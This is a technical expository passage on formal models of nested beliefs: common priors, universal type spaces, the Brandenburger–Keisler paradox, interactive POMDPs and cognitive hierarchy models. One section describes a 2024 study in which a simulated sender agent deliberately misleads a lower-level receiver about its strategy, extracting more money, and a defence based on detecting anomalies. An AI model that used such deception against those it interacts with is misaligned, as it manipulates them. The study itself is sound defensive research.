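Whether this counts as having a common prior depends on the definition. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012) requires only that, from any state, the set of states reachable through the players' information has positive prior probability, so some individual states can have probability 0. The distribution for the untouched key meets this requirement, but Anna's actual beliefs do not follow from it, because nobody can update on an event of probability 0.

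A small change restores a common prior that covers the actual situation. Suppose P assigns probability 0.001 to Anna moving the key while Ben looks, 0.009 to her moving it while he does not, and 0.99 to her leaving it alone. After moving the key, Anna still assigns 0.9 to Ben not having looked. If Ben saw nothing, he now assigns about 0.991 to the key being in the drawer, instead of 1. A common prior therefore allows false beliefs that are almost certain, but it rules out certainty of something false in any situation that has positive prior probability.

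Suppose Ben offers to pay Anna 1 if she moved the key and he did not look, and she offers to pay him 5 if she moved it and he looked. If she never moved it, neither pays. In the original type space, Anna of type a expects to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4, and Ben of type b-saw is certain that he will gain 5. The other two types are certain that the key has not moved and expect no gain or loss. No type therefore expects to lose, and some expect to gain. *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (2025) builds on Stephen Morris's 1994 theorem that a finite type space allows a bet of this kind exactly when no common prior gives positive probability to every state. With the modified prior, Ben would expect a small loss if he saw nothing, so he would refuse the bet.

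Defenders of the common prior hold that people's probabilities should differ only because their information does. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with a common prior cannot have common knowledge that they give different probabilities to the same event. For games with three or more players, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes a theorem that the players' expectations about one another's actions form a Nash equilibrium if the players are rational, each is certain that the others are rational, those expectations are common knowledge, and the players have a common prior under which their choices are independent. Without the common prior, only the weaker conclusion about dominated strategies follows.

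The main objection to a common prior is that it is unclear whose belief it represents. It looks like a belief that everyone held before receiving any private information, but the players in Harsanyi's problem may never have been in that position. In a finite model, a separate prior for each player can always generate that player's beliefs. In the moved-key example, Anna's prior makes it nine times as likely that she moved the key unseen as that she moved it while Ben watched, and Ben's prior assigns zero probability to her moving it unseen. Requiring the two priors to be the same is a further assumption, and a framework for false belief has good reason not to build it in. Some influence-diagram models of games do not assume a common prior.

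### Is there a type for every hierarchy?

The four types above leave out almost every possible state of mind, including an Anna who gives 0.8 to Ben not having looked. Any finite type space in effect assumes that the players rule out all the beliefs it omits. Meier notes that an analysis based on a single type space could therefore miss a type that matters. Theorists have looked for a space without such gaps, and three properties are easy to confuse:

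- A type space is universal if every type space over the same S maps into it in exactly one way that preserves beliefs.
- It is complete if every probability distribution over states and the other player's types is the belief of some type.
- It contains every hierarchy if each consistent belief hierarchy belongs to some type.

As Siniscalchi presents it, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel's 1993 construction has all three, provided the third excludes players who doubt each other's consistency. The construction starts with all consistent hierarchies. By Kolmogorov's extension theorem, a consistent sequence of beliefs at every finite order determines exactly one probability distribution over S and the other player's entire hierarchies.

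A player with a consistent hierarchy might think that the other player's is inconsistent. Brandenburger and Dekel therefore keep only the hierarchies of players who are certain that the other's hierarchy is consistent, then only those of players who are certain that the other passes this test too, and so on. *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Measurable Uniformizations* (2025) calls the hierarchies that pass every test "hereditarily coherent". Let H be the set of these hierarchies. Each member of H corresponds to exactly one distribution over S × H, and each such distribution corresponds to a member of H, so the hierarchies themselves can serve as types.

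The existence theorems differ mainly in what they assume about S. The first two in the table require a topology on S, a structure that specifies which points are close to one another. A finite S, like the one in the moved-key example, satisfies the assumptions of all three.

| Theorem | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir (1985) | S is a compact Hausdorff space, and beliefs satisfy a regularity condition. | There is a universal type space, built from consistent hierarchies. |
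| Brandenburger and Dekel (1993) | S is a Polish space, such as a finite set or the real line. | The hierarchies with common certainty of consistency form a complete, universal type space. |
| Aviad Heifetz and Dov Samet (1998) | S is any set with a suitable family of events that have probabilities. | There is a universal type space. |

Heifetz and Samet's generality means that Kolmogorov's theorem, which needs topological assumptions, no longer applies. Without those assumptions, a sequence of beliefs may be consistent at every finite order and still not extend to a distribution over complete hierarchies. Heifetz and Samet gave an example in 1999 of a consistent hierarchy that is not a type. Guarino (2017), in *The Topology-Free Construction of the Universal Type Structure for Conditional Probability Systems*, concludes that without a topology, types and consistent hierarchies are not the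 same thing.

Pintér (2018), in *Every hierarchy of beliefs is a type*, proves the title's claim using a narrower definition of a hierarchy. It excludes Heifetz and Samet's example, so the two results don't conflict. Under this definition, players learn nothing new about the world just by working through their own higher-order beliefs.

Pintér also reports that no topological type space contains every topological type space. This does not contradict Mertens and Zamir or Brandenburger and Dekel, whose spaces contain all the hierarchies that meet each paper's assumptions. Friedenberg and Keisler (2020) show that without further conditions, even a complete type space need not contain every hierarchy.

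Other negative results come from changing what counts as a belief or an event. Meier drops the usual assumption that probabilities add up over infinite sequences of exclusive events, because Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice guarantee this only for finitely many events. A universal type space still exists if there is a fixed limit on how many events can be combined into a new one. But none exists if every set of states must count as an event and there are at least two players and two states of nature. However far the hierarchy is extended beyond the finite orders, some types agree on everything up to that point and differ later, so no single space can contain them all.

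Economists also model knowledge without probabilities, by specifying which sets of worlds each player can tell apart. These models have no universal structure. There is a universal space for knowledge and probabilistic belief together, but Pintér (2013) proves in *On the completeness of the universal knowledge-belief space* that it is not complete.

Where a universal type space exists, it is far too large to compute with. Zhou (2014), in *Probability Logic for Harsanyi Type Spaces*, shows that in a simplified language with finitely many basic statements and grades of probability, one agent has finitely many possible states of mind, but two agents have as many as there are real numbers. Computer programs can be listed one by one, so there are too few to represent every type, which matters for interactive POMDPs. *Data as Commodity* (2025), a paper on pricing information, calls the universal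 space "the correct general answer" and "useless for computation".

### The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

In 2006, Brandenburger and Keisler, in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games*, found a combination of beliefs that cannot occur. With Anna and Ben as the players, it is:

Anna believes that Ben assumes that Anna believes that Ben's assumption is wrong.

To assume something, in this sense, is to have it as one's strongest belief. Suppose Ben considers a the only possible type for Anna. He believes both that she is of type a and that she is of type a or a0, but he assumes only the first.

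A contradiction arises if Anna believes that Ben assumes that she believes his assumption is wrong. If she does believe it is wrong, then what she thinks Ben assumes is true. She knows her own beliefs, so she thinks his assumption is right. If she does not believe it is wrong, then what she thinks he assumes is false. She knows this too, so she believes his assumption is wrong.

*From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (Abramsky and Zvesper, 2010) gives a short formal version that uses only the types each type considers possible, without probabilities. Let D be the set of Anna's types x for which no type of Ben that x considers possible also considers x possible. Suppose some type x₀ of Anna considers at least one type of Ben possible and believes that Ben assumes D.

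1. If x₀ is in D, take any type of Ben that x₀ considers possible. It assumes D, so it considers every type in D possible, including x₀. That is a mutual match, so x₀ is not in D.
2. If x₀ is not in D, it has a mutual match. That type of Ben assumes D and considers x₀ possible, so x₀ is in D.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no such x₀ exists. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) treats the sentence as an example of an unbelievable formula. It also proves a version for any number of agents, in which the first believes that the second believes that ... the last assumes D.

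A model is assumption-complete for a collection of sets if, for every set of one player's types in the collection, some type of the other player assumes exactly that set. The paradox shows that no model can be assumption-complete for all the sets definable from the two players' possibility relations in first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". If a model were, some type of Ben would assume D, because D is definable. The set of Ben's types that assume D is also definable, so some type of Anna would assume that set, and that type would be the impossible x₀.

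No model can be assumption-complete for all sets of types either, but that follows from counting, since a set always has more subsets than members. Counting is not enough to prove Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem, because there are only countably many defining formulas. *A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) notes that a language needs only a few kinds of formula for the contradiction, including the one for D. Brandenburger and Keisler conclude that if players can use the same formal language as the theorist who studies them, there are statements they can think about but cannot assume.

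The theorem does not affect the universal type space of Brandenburger and Dekel, which is complete in a different sense. Every probability distribution is the belief of some type, but a definable set need not be exactly what some type considers possible. Assumption-complete models also exist for more limited collections of sets. Abramsky and Zvesper explain that the contradiction depends on the "no" in the definition of D, and that logics without negation avoid it. Thomas Mariotti, Martin Meier and Michele Piccione give another construction, which limits the players' assumptions to compact sets in a suitable topological space.

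### Types and possible worlds

Type spaces are closely related to the Kripke models of epistemic logic. Bjorndahl and Halpern compare them with probability frames, in which every world gives each agent a probability distribution over worlds. A type space can easily be turned into a probability frame by treating each combination of a state and one type per player as a world. The moved-key example has two states and two types for each person, so it has eight worlds, but only three matter in the actual situation: (jar, a, b-saw), (jar, a, b-not) and (drawer, a0, b-not). These are the worlds w1, w2 and w3 of the Kripke model, with probabilities on the arrows. At w1 and w2, Anna gives probability 0.1 to w1 and 0.9 to w2.

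The reverse translation is harder because nothing in a probability frame separates the basic facts about a world from the agents' beliefs there. Bjorndahl and Halpern use a formal language to separate them. It is the language of epistemic logic with a probability added to each belief operator: B(i, θ, φ) means that agent i gives φ a probability of at least θ. The translation then has three steps:

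1. Describe each world by the set of all formulas that are true there.
2. Take the formulas without belief operators as the state, and those about agent i's beliefs as agent i's type.
3. Give each type the probabilities that its formulas specify.

Anna has the same beliefs at w1 and w2, so both worlds give her type a. Ben has the same beliefs at w2 and w3, so both worlds give him type b-not. The translation recovers the four original types.

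The result depends on how much the language can express. If θ can be any rational number between 0 and 1, the formulas fix each probability exactly. If θ can only be 1, the formulas can express whether Anna is certain of something but cannot distinguish 0.9 from 0.6. The creaking floorboard, which lowered her probability that Ben had not looked from 0.9 to 0.6, would then leave her type unchanged.

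Bjorndahl and Halpern use the same method to build a universal type space. They take every complete description that could be true at some world of some model, treat each description as a world, and translate the result into types. Logicians call such a construction a canonical model and usually build it from sets of formulas that do not contradict one another according to the axioms. With probabilities, however, the formulas in such a set may not all be true at any world. For example, a set might contain the statements that Anna gives φ a probability of at least 0.8, at least 0.89, at least 0.899 and so on, along with the statement that she gives it less than 0.9. Any finite number of these statements can be true together, but not all of them. Bjorndahl and Halpern therefore use only sets whose formulas are all true together at some world of some model.

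Zhou deals with the same difficulty by adding to the logic a rule with infinitely many premises: if the probability of φ is at least s for every s below r, then it is at least r. Two other axioms make agents certain of which probabilities they assign and which they do not. Zhou proves that the system is complete for Harsanyi's type spaces, meaning that every formula true in all of them is provable. Certainty, or belief with probability 1, obeys the KD45 axioms, so plain belief in a Kripke model corresponds to certainty in a type space. But Zhou also proves that no formula about probabilities alone can define knowledge.

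### What type spaces leave open

Type spaces define beliefs of every order exactly, including false ones, and a player can attribute to others a mind as complicated as the player's own. But type spaces are static. After the creak, Anna gives 0.4 to (jar, b-saw) and 0.6 to (jar, b-not), so she needs a new type. If Ben does not know that she heard anything, his type b-saw must remain certain that Anna has type a. The modeller has to work this out by hand, whereas the generic actions of dynamic epistemic logic would derive it from who observed what.

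A partial remedy is to replace each type's single distribution with a conditional probability system, which lists what the player would believe after various events, including those the player had given probability 0. Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi constructed a universal type space of this kind in 1999, and Guarino did so without topological assumptions. In Guarino's version, players can directly learn only about the states of nature, so Anna could learn that a floorboard creaked but could not directly learn that Ben had changed his mind.

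Agents in type spaces are logically omniscient, as in epistemic logic, and have exact probabilities at infinitely many orders of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that these models cannot represent an agent who has never thought of a possibility, since giving something probability 0 is different from being unable to conceive of it.

Finally, Harsanyi's formalism does not explain where types come from or how to tell which type a person, animal or program has. Behaviour gives only partial evidence. If losing the key has a utility of −10 for Anna and carrying it has −2, she leaves it in the jar whenever her probability that Ben looked is below 0.2. Her choice therefore cannot distinguish type a from infinitely many others. *Strategic Type Spaces* (2026) removes some of the distinctions that choices cannot reveal by describing players through their best replies at successive rounds of reasoning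 instead of their full hierarchies. An observer who does not know Anna's utilities learns even less from her choice, because if losing the key had a utility of −5, she would leave it in the jar at any probability below 0.4.

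## Interactive POMDPs: planning with beliefs about other agents' beliefs

An interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, puts types inside a planning problem. This adds a rule for updating beliefs as events unfold and a way to plan several steps ahead, both of which type spaces lack. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) extends the ordinary POMDP by adding models of the other agents to the state. An agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the world and these models together, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward.

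I-POMDPs extend the Recursive Modeling Method, which Gmytrasiewicz and Edmund Durfee published in 2000, by adding belief updating and sequential planning. The earlier method also predicts other agents through nested models. One of its simplest models is the no-information model, in which all of an agent's actions are equally likely.

An agent in an I-POMDP predicts what other agents will do and plays a best response to those predictions, whether or not the result is a Nash equilibrium. An ordinary POMDP treats another agent as noise, with a fixed probability of changing something in the environment, so the planner can never learn that the other agent has become more or less likely to act. Game theorists would usually look for a Nash equilibrium, but a game may have several, and an equilibrium doesn't specify what to do if the others depart from it.

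### Types, frames and interactive states

Take two agents, i and j, and look at the problem from i's side.

- A frame is everything about j that matters to its choices except its beliefs: its possible actions and observations, the probabilities that govern them, its rewards, and how it weighs rewards over time.
- A type is a frame together with a belief. It therefore covers preferences and abilities as well as a belief hierarchy.
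- An intentional model is a type plus the assumption that j chooses optimally given that type.
- A subintentional model predicts j's actions without attributing beliefs or goals to it. The no-information model is one example, and a simple machine that switches between a few internal states is another.
- An interactive state is a pair consisting of a physical state and a model of j.

Agent i's belief is a probability distribution over interactive states.

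Two assumptions keep the agents autonomous. Under model non-manipulability, no action changes another agent's model directly, so Anna can change Ben's mind only by changing something he can observe. Under model non-observability, no agent observes another's model directly, so Anna has to infer what Ben thinks from what she sees and hears.

Since j's type may contain beliefs about i's type, the nesting can be infinite. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore define finitely nested I-POMDPs from the bottom up. A level-0 belief is a distribution over physical states alone, and a level-0 agent treats other agents as noise. A level-1 belief is a distribution over physical states and level-0 models of the other agent, a level-2 belief extends this to models up to level 1, and so on. A belief at level l includes beliefs up to order l + 1.

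For the moved key, let the physical state record where the key is and whether Ben is at the window. Anna's level-1 belief is then:

| Physical state | Ben's level-0 belief | Anna's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the jar, Ben at the window | Certain that the key is in the jar | 0.1 |
| Key in the jar, Ben elsewhere | Certain that the key is in the drawer | 0.9 |

Ben's level-2 belief gives probability 1 to a single interactive state, in which the key is in the jar, he is at the window, and Anna has the level-1 belief in the table.

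This reproduces Ben's beliefs up to the third order but omits one of Anna's. In the story, she gives probability 0.9 to Ben believing that she believes the key is in the drawer. A level-0 Ben has no beliefs about her beliefs, so a level-1 Anna cannot hold this belief. The modeller can raise her to level 2, but Ben then needs level 3 to represent her fully. The type space needs only four types because it allows circular references, which finite nesting rules out.

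### Updating a belief that contains another belief

After acting and observing something, agent i updates its belief in four steps:

1. Predict j's action. For each type that j might have, i solves j's planning problem. It divides the probability equally among j's optimal actions and gives the others 0.
2. Predict how the two agents' actions change the physical state.
3. Predict what j observes in the new state, and update j's belief accordingly.
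4. Multiply the probability of each resulting interactive state by the probability of i's own observation there, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

As a formula, the new probability of physical state s′ and type θ′ is

b′(s′, θ′) = β Σ b(s, θ) Σ Pr(aⱼ | θ) T(s, a, s′) Oᵢ(s′, a, oᵢ) Σ Oⱼ(s′, a, oⱼ) τ(θ, aⱼ, oⱼ, θ′).

The first sum runs over the earlier interactive states in which j had the same frame, the second over j's actions aⱼ, and the third over j's observations oⱼ. Here a is the pair of both agents' actions, T is the probability that these actions change the state from s to s′, and Oᵢ and Oⱼ are the probabilities of the agents' observations. τ is 1 if an agent of type θ would become type θ′ after doing aⱼ and observing oⱼ, and 0 otherwise. β rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to 1. If j also models i, computing τ uses the same formula one level down, and the recursion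 ends at level 0 with an ordinary POMDP update.

When Anna hears the floorboard creak, this update raises her probability that Ben looked from 0.1 to 0.4, as before. It also determines what Ben should now believe about Anna. Suppose Ben knows how likely the board is to creak but cannot tell whether Anna heard it. For him, there is a 0.6 chance that she heard it and now assigns probability 0.4 to his having looked, and a 0.4 chance that she heard nothing and her probability fell to 0.04 / 0.85, or about 0.05. With the utilities given earlier, she pockets the key if her probability is above 0.2, so Ben should expect her to pocket it with probability 0.6.

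### The tiger game

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi illustrate the framework with a two-agent version of a standard POMDP problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. An agent that listens hears a growl, which comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time.

With one step left, an agent that assigns probability p to the tiger being on the left expects 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100 from opening the right door. Listening yields −1, so opening the right door is better only if 110p − 100 > −1, or p > 99/110 = 0.9. By symmetry, the agent opens the left door if p is below 0.1. Starting from 0.5, one growl from the left raises p to 0.85, which is still below 0.9, and a second raises it to about 0.97.

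In the two-agent version, when either agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind a random door for the next step. The other agent's choices don't affect an agent's immediate payoff, but if the other agent opens a door, what the agent has heard so far no longer indicates where the tiger is. A listening agent also hears a creak from the left, a creak from the right, or silence. This signal correctly indicates the other agent's action 90% of the time.

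Let i be a level-1 agent that knows j's frame and knows that j starts at 0.5. At 0.5, j's best action is to listen, so i predicts that j listens and then moves to 0.85 or 0.15, depending on the growl. Agent i listens too, and hears a growl from the left and no creak. The probability of this observation is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135 if it is on the right. The update gives:

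| Tiger | j's probability that it is on the left | i's probability before its own observation | i's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.1275 |

Agent i now assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left and 0.745 to j also thinking the left is more likely. If both agents listen again and i hears another growl from the left, i can predict what j will do with one step remaining. Two growls from the same side make j confident enough to open the opposite door, so i assigns a probability of about 0.70 to j opening the right door, 0.04 to j opening the left door and 0.26 to j listening again.

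An ordinary POMDP would give these actions the same probabilities at every step. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the I-POMDP with an ordinary POMDP in which j opens each door with probability 0.1 and listens with probability 0.8. These probabilities are correct for a single step if i knows nothing about j's belief p. If every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely, p is above 0.9 a tenth of the time and below 0.1 a tenth of the time.

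With one step to plan, the two approaches are therefore equally good. With two steps, the I-POMDP does better because i knows that j behaves differently when fewer steps remain. With three, i also gains from tracking j's beliefs. In one case, after one round of listening, i assigns probability 0.966 to j listening again, while the probability under the noise model is still 0.8.

Modelling j also changes how i responds to a creak. Suppose i is fairly sure where the tiger is, listens once more and hears a door creak. It infers that j has probably opened a door and moved the tiger, and that j, now uninformed, will open no door for the next two steps. Two growls from the same side are then enough for i to open the opposite door, even if this goes against its original belief. An agent that treats j as noise cannot make this inference. Still, i earns less than it would alone, because j destroys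 information by opening doors. The comparison with the noise model gives the I-POMDP an advantage, since i knows everything about j except its belief.

### What nesting costs

With infinite nesting, belief updates and optimal plans are only asymptotically computable. A program can produce better and better approximations, but in general it cannot finish with the exact answer.

Finite nesting makes the recursion stop. If an agent considers at most M models at each level, solving an I-POMDP of level l requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs. For M = 10, that is about 1,000 at level 3 and about a million at level 6. At level 3, each of the ten level-2 models requires solving ten level-1 models, and each of those requires solving ten level-0 models.

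Under this limit on the number of models, the problem is PSPACE-hard for a finite number of steps and undecidable for an infinite number. Both results already hold for ordinary POMDPs, so nesting multiplies the computation but does not cause the undecidability. As in ordinary POMDPs, value iteration, the standard method of computing each belief's value by looking one step further ahead each round, converges to a single solution. If the agent discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, each round removes at least a tenth of the remaining error.

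The limit M is a major restriction, because there are infinitely many level-0 types even in the tiger game, where j's level-0 belief can be any number between 0 and 1.

Level-2 beliefs are hard even to write down. In the tiger game, a level-0 belief is one number. A level-1 belief is a pair of curves, one for each position of the tiger, that show how probable each value of the other agent's level-0 belief is. A level-2 belief assigns probabilities to such pairs of curves, and because the curves can have any shape, no fixed number of parameters can describe them all.

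*Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009) proves that beliefs at level 2 and above are, in their general form, strictly partial recursive functions, which give no value for some inputs. The proof measures the complexity of a level-1 belief by the length of the shortest program that computes it. This length has no upper limit, so no program for a level-2 belief can return a probability for every level-1 belief that the other agent might have.

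A computable agent therefore cannot have "a belief about all lower-level beliefs", because it assigns some of them no probability at all, not even 0. Type spaces avoid the problem because types need not be computable. Ben's level-2 belief about Anna also avoids it, because it concerns only one level-1 belief. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz recommend restricting beliefs to families with a bounded number of parameters. In their experiments with the tiger game, a level-2 agent considers just two possible level-1 beliefs and gives each probability 0.5. The drawback is that an agent can never learn the other agent's real belief if that belief is not among those it considers.

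### The choice of level-0 model

Every prediction in a finitely nested I-POMDP depends on what the modeller assumes at level 0. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's level-0 agents treat all of the other agent's actions as equally likely, a simple assumption that is rarely true of an agent with goals.

An I-POMDP player can do badly when its assumptions about the opponent are wrong. *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) tested a level-1 player in a zero-sum game with ten states. The player assumed that its opponent was a level-0 agent with imperfect observations. It won against such an opponent but lost heavily to one that could see the true state.

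Hoang and Low's own method, I-POMDP Lite, predicts the opponent with a nested MDP. An MDP is a POMDP in which the agent sees the state. The nested version assumes that the opponent sees everything and believes that the player does too. At each level, it treats the opponent as a mixture of all lower levels, an idea from the cognitive hierarchy model of games. The player itself still has imperfect observations, but it needs to track only the physical state, and the cost of predicting the opponent grows linearly with the number of levels. The scores are total discounted rewards, averaged over 1,000 contests of 40 rounds:

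| Player | Steps planned ahead | Opponent with imperfect observations | Opponent that sees the state | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-POMDP | 2 | 13.33 | −37.88 | 177 seconds |
| I-POMDP Lite | 1 | 15.22 | 15.18 | 0.02 seconds |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 17.43 | 24.67 | 24 seconds |

The I-POMDP player ran out of memory when planning three steps ahead. But I-POMDP Lite won while planning only one step ahead, so the I-POMDP player's short horizon does not explain its loss. However, the second opponent suited I-POMDP Lite because it behaved exactly as the method assumes.

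I-POMDP Lite assumes that the opponent always sees the state, so it cannot represent an opponent's false beliefs about the state, which is essential to theory of mind. In the moved-key example, Anna would have to assume that Ben knows where the key is, and a child who reasoned this way would fail the chocolate task. Hoang and Low prove that the simplification does little harm when the opponent's observations and the effects of actions are almost certain, but false beliefs matter most when observations are poor.

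A player can also exploit an opponent that reasons at a lower level. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) simulates a repeated ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver part of one unit of money, and both get nothing if the receiver refuses. The receiver thinks the sender either makes random offers or is a simple self-interested agent that will raise its offer after a refusal. Refusing makes sense only against the self-interested sender.

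A sender that models this receiver can pretend to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a simple self-interested sender would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver stays convinced that the offers are random, because a random sender is as likely to produce that sequence as any other, and keeps accepting them. On average, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's preferences.

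The true explanation is not among the receiver's hypotheses. Giving the receiver another level of recursion would still leave it vulnerable to a sender one level higher, and two agents that each modelled the other completely would have to model themselves. Alon and colleagues instead let the receiver check whether the offers and rewards are consistent with its own model. If they aren't, it stops relying on that model and switches to a defensive policy, such as refusing to play on, which can deter the deceiver even if the receiver doesn't understand the deception. This defence made the outcomes more equal in their simulations, although they concede that an even more sophisticated sender could take it into account.

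### Approximate solutions

Most later work tries to reduce the amount of computation. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's interactive particle filter replaces a full probability distribution with a sample of interactive states, called particles. Each particle contains a physical state and a belief held by the other agent, which at higher levels is itself a set of particles. The filter predicts the other agent's action in each particle, updates the belief inside it, weights the particle by how well it fits the observations, and draws a new sample in proportion to the weights.

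In the tiger game with 1,000 particles, a level-1 update took 0.33 seconds, compared with 85 seconds for a method that covers the space of beliefs with a regular grid. A level-2 update took almost 12 minutes, compared with 77 minutes for the grid method. These times are from a desktop computer of the 2000s, but level 2 would still take much longer than level 1 on a faster one, because the total number of particles grows exponentially with the level. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz could derive useful error bounds only for level 1. At higher levels, a small error in the other agent's belief can change its predicted action, which may lead to the worst possible response.

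The number of possible futures also makes planning difficult. In the tiger game, an agent has three actions and six possible observations, so each step multiplies the number of beliefs it might reach by 18. Considering only a sample of the possible observations cut the time for a four-step plan from 19 minutes to 3 and made seven-step plans feasible. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) adapts a more selective tree search to I-POMDPs. The search uses simulated futures to decide which parts of the tree to explore. Alon and colleagues' deceptive sender plans with this kind of search.

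Neural networks can reduce the number of hypotheses an agent has to examine. In *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023), Jha, Le and colleagues describe a grid world in which Alice wants to put two of ten blocks side by side and Bob wants to either help or hinder her. Neither knows the other's goal. An observer has to work out Bob's goal from their movements, which requires inferring what Bob thinks Alice wants. Alice has 45 possible goals and Bob has two, which makes 90 combinations.

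Their network proposes a few likely goals for Alice, and a conventional planner then tests how well each explains what happened. With only six particles, the method was about as accurate as checking all 90 combinations. The network's top prediction of Alice's goal was right only about 17% of the time, but its proposals only need to be better than random. A network trained to predict Bob's goal directly, without explicit nested reasoning, did poorly.

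An agent can sometimes track the full hierarchy of beliefs without cutting it off. Zettlemoyer, Milch and Kaelbling, in *Multi-Agent Filtering with Infinitely Nested Beliefs*, give an algorithm that stores a finite representation from which it can generate an infinite sequence of nested beliefs. In some cases, it can update this representation exactly in constant time. The algorithm only tracks beliefs, whereas an agent in an I-POMDP also has to plan.

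An I-POMDP can be useful even if it only tracks beliefs. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) uses one to track second-order theory of mind but does not solve it, because solving it takes the most computation. In the study, 30 people taught a rule to a software learner by sorting cards into two bins. The learner estimated what the teacher thought it knew, allowing for two common biases in human reasoning. When it detected that the teacher was mistaken about what it knew, it told the teacher which possibility it had not yet ruled out.

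After such corrections, people chose more informative cards than after two-part feedback from learners that did not model the teacher's beliefs. They also rated the feedback more useful, at 3.62 on average compared with 3.14. But the teaching sessions did not take less time, and many participants could not tell the learners apart. Callaghan and colleagues attribute this partly to the simplicity of the task. They add that the approach will not scale to harder tasks or richer models of people until I-POMDPs require less computation.

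## Agents that reason a fixed number of steps about each other

An agent in an I-POMDP must consider infinitely many hypotheses about another agent. Economists who study how people play games in the laboratory often use a much smaller set. They describe each player by the number of steps of reasoning the player takes about the others.

### Level-k reasoning and the cognitive hierarchy

In level-k models, a level-0 player does not reason about the others and either chooses at random or follows a simple rule. A level-1 player plays a best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player to level-1 players, and so on.

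The usual example is the beauty contest game, named after John Maynard Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a newspaper competition in which readers guess which faces other readers will find prettiest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random choices average 50, so a level-1 player picks about 33 and a level-2 player about 22. Repeating this reasoning forever leads to 0, the only Nash equilibrium. Real groups usually average between 20 and 35, though they move close to 0 if they play repeatedly.

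Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, give the players more realistic beliefs. A player who takes k steps thinks that the others take anywhere from 0 to k − 1 steps. The player judges the relative numbers of these less sophisticated players correctly but overlooks everyone who thinks as hard or harder. The share of players who take k steps follows a Poisson distribution:

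f(k) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

Here λ is the average number of steps. Each share is λ/k times the previous one, so high numbers of steps are rare, which fits the idea that each further step puts more strain on working memory. With λ = 1.5, the two models give these guesses in a large beauty contest:

| Steps | Share of players | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy | Guess in the level-k model |
|---|---|---|---|
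| 0 | 22% | Random, averaging 50 | Random, averaging 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 26.7 | 22.2 |
| 3 | 13% | 23.9 | 14.8 |

A two-step player in the cognitive hierarchy expects 40% of the others to take no steps and 60% to take one. The player therefore expects their guesses to average 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. As the number of steps rises, players' beliefs approach the true distribution. In the level-k model, their beliefs move away from it, because a level-10 player thinks everyone else is at level 9. Camerer and colleagues nevertheless found that the level-k model fitted the data about as well.

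### How many steps people take

Camerer and colleagues estimated λ for 24 beauty contests. The estimates have a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30, though the paper swaps the two labels. They vary widely between groups: 3.7 for game theorists, 2.8 for portfolio managers, 1.1 for 80-year-olds and 1.0 for chief executives. The estimates were close to 0 when the target was more than the average, in which case players should have chosen very high numbers.

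Camerer and colleagues also examined 60 other games: 33 with two to four strategies, 22 whose equilibria require players to randomise, and five versions of a market entry game. The median estimate was 1.55, and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. The researchers suggest 1.5 as a good guess for a new game.

In the entry game, twelve players decide at the same time whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number who enter is usually close to the number the market can hold, even though the players cannot communicate. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that this looked "like magic". In the cognitive hierarchy model, players who reason more steps enter when they expect too few of the less sophisticated players to enter and stay out when they expect too many, so they behave almost as if they were moving last.

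The model failed badly in three of the games. Many people chose the equilibrium strategy, which no number of steps leads to, so the best estimate of λ was 0. Estimates also depend on the method. *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2022) cites James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown's estimate of an average of about 0.5 steps.

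### Beliefs about levels

Zhu and colleagues base their framework for multi-agent theory of mind on the cognitive hierarchy. The agents interact in a stochastic game, which is an MDP with several agents, each with its own actions and rewards. The three central concepts of theory of mind then have the following definitions:

- A goal is a reward function.
- An intention is a policy for maximising the agent's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. It depends only on the current state.
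- A belief is a probability distribution over the levels at which the other agents reason.

The levels follow a Poisson distribution with mean λ, which the agent does not know. Its prior for λ is the Gamma distribution Gamma(a, b), which has mean a/b and density proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). If an opponent then plays at level k, Bayes' rule multiplies this density by e^(−λ) λᵏ. The result is another Gamma distribution, so the agent can update its belief by adding k to a and 1 to b.

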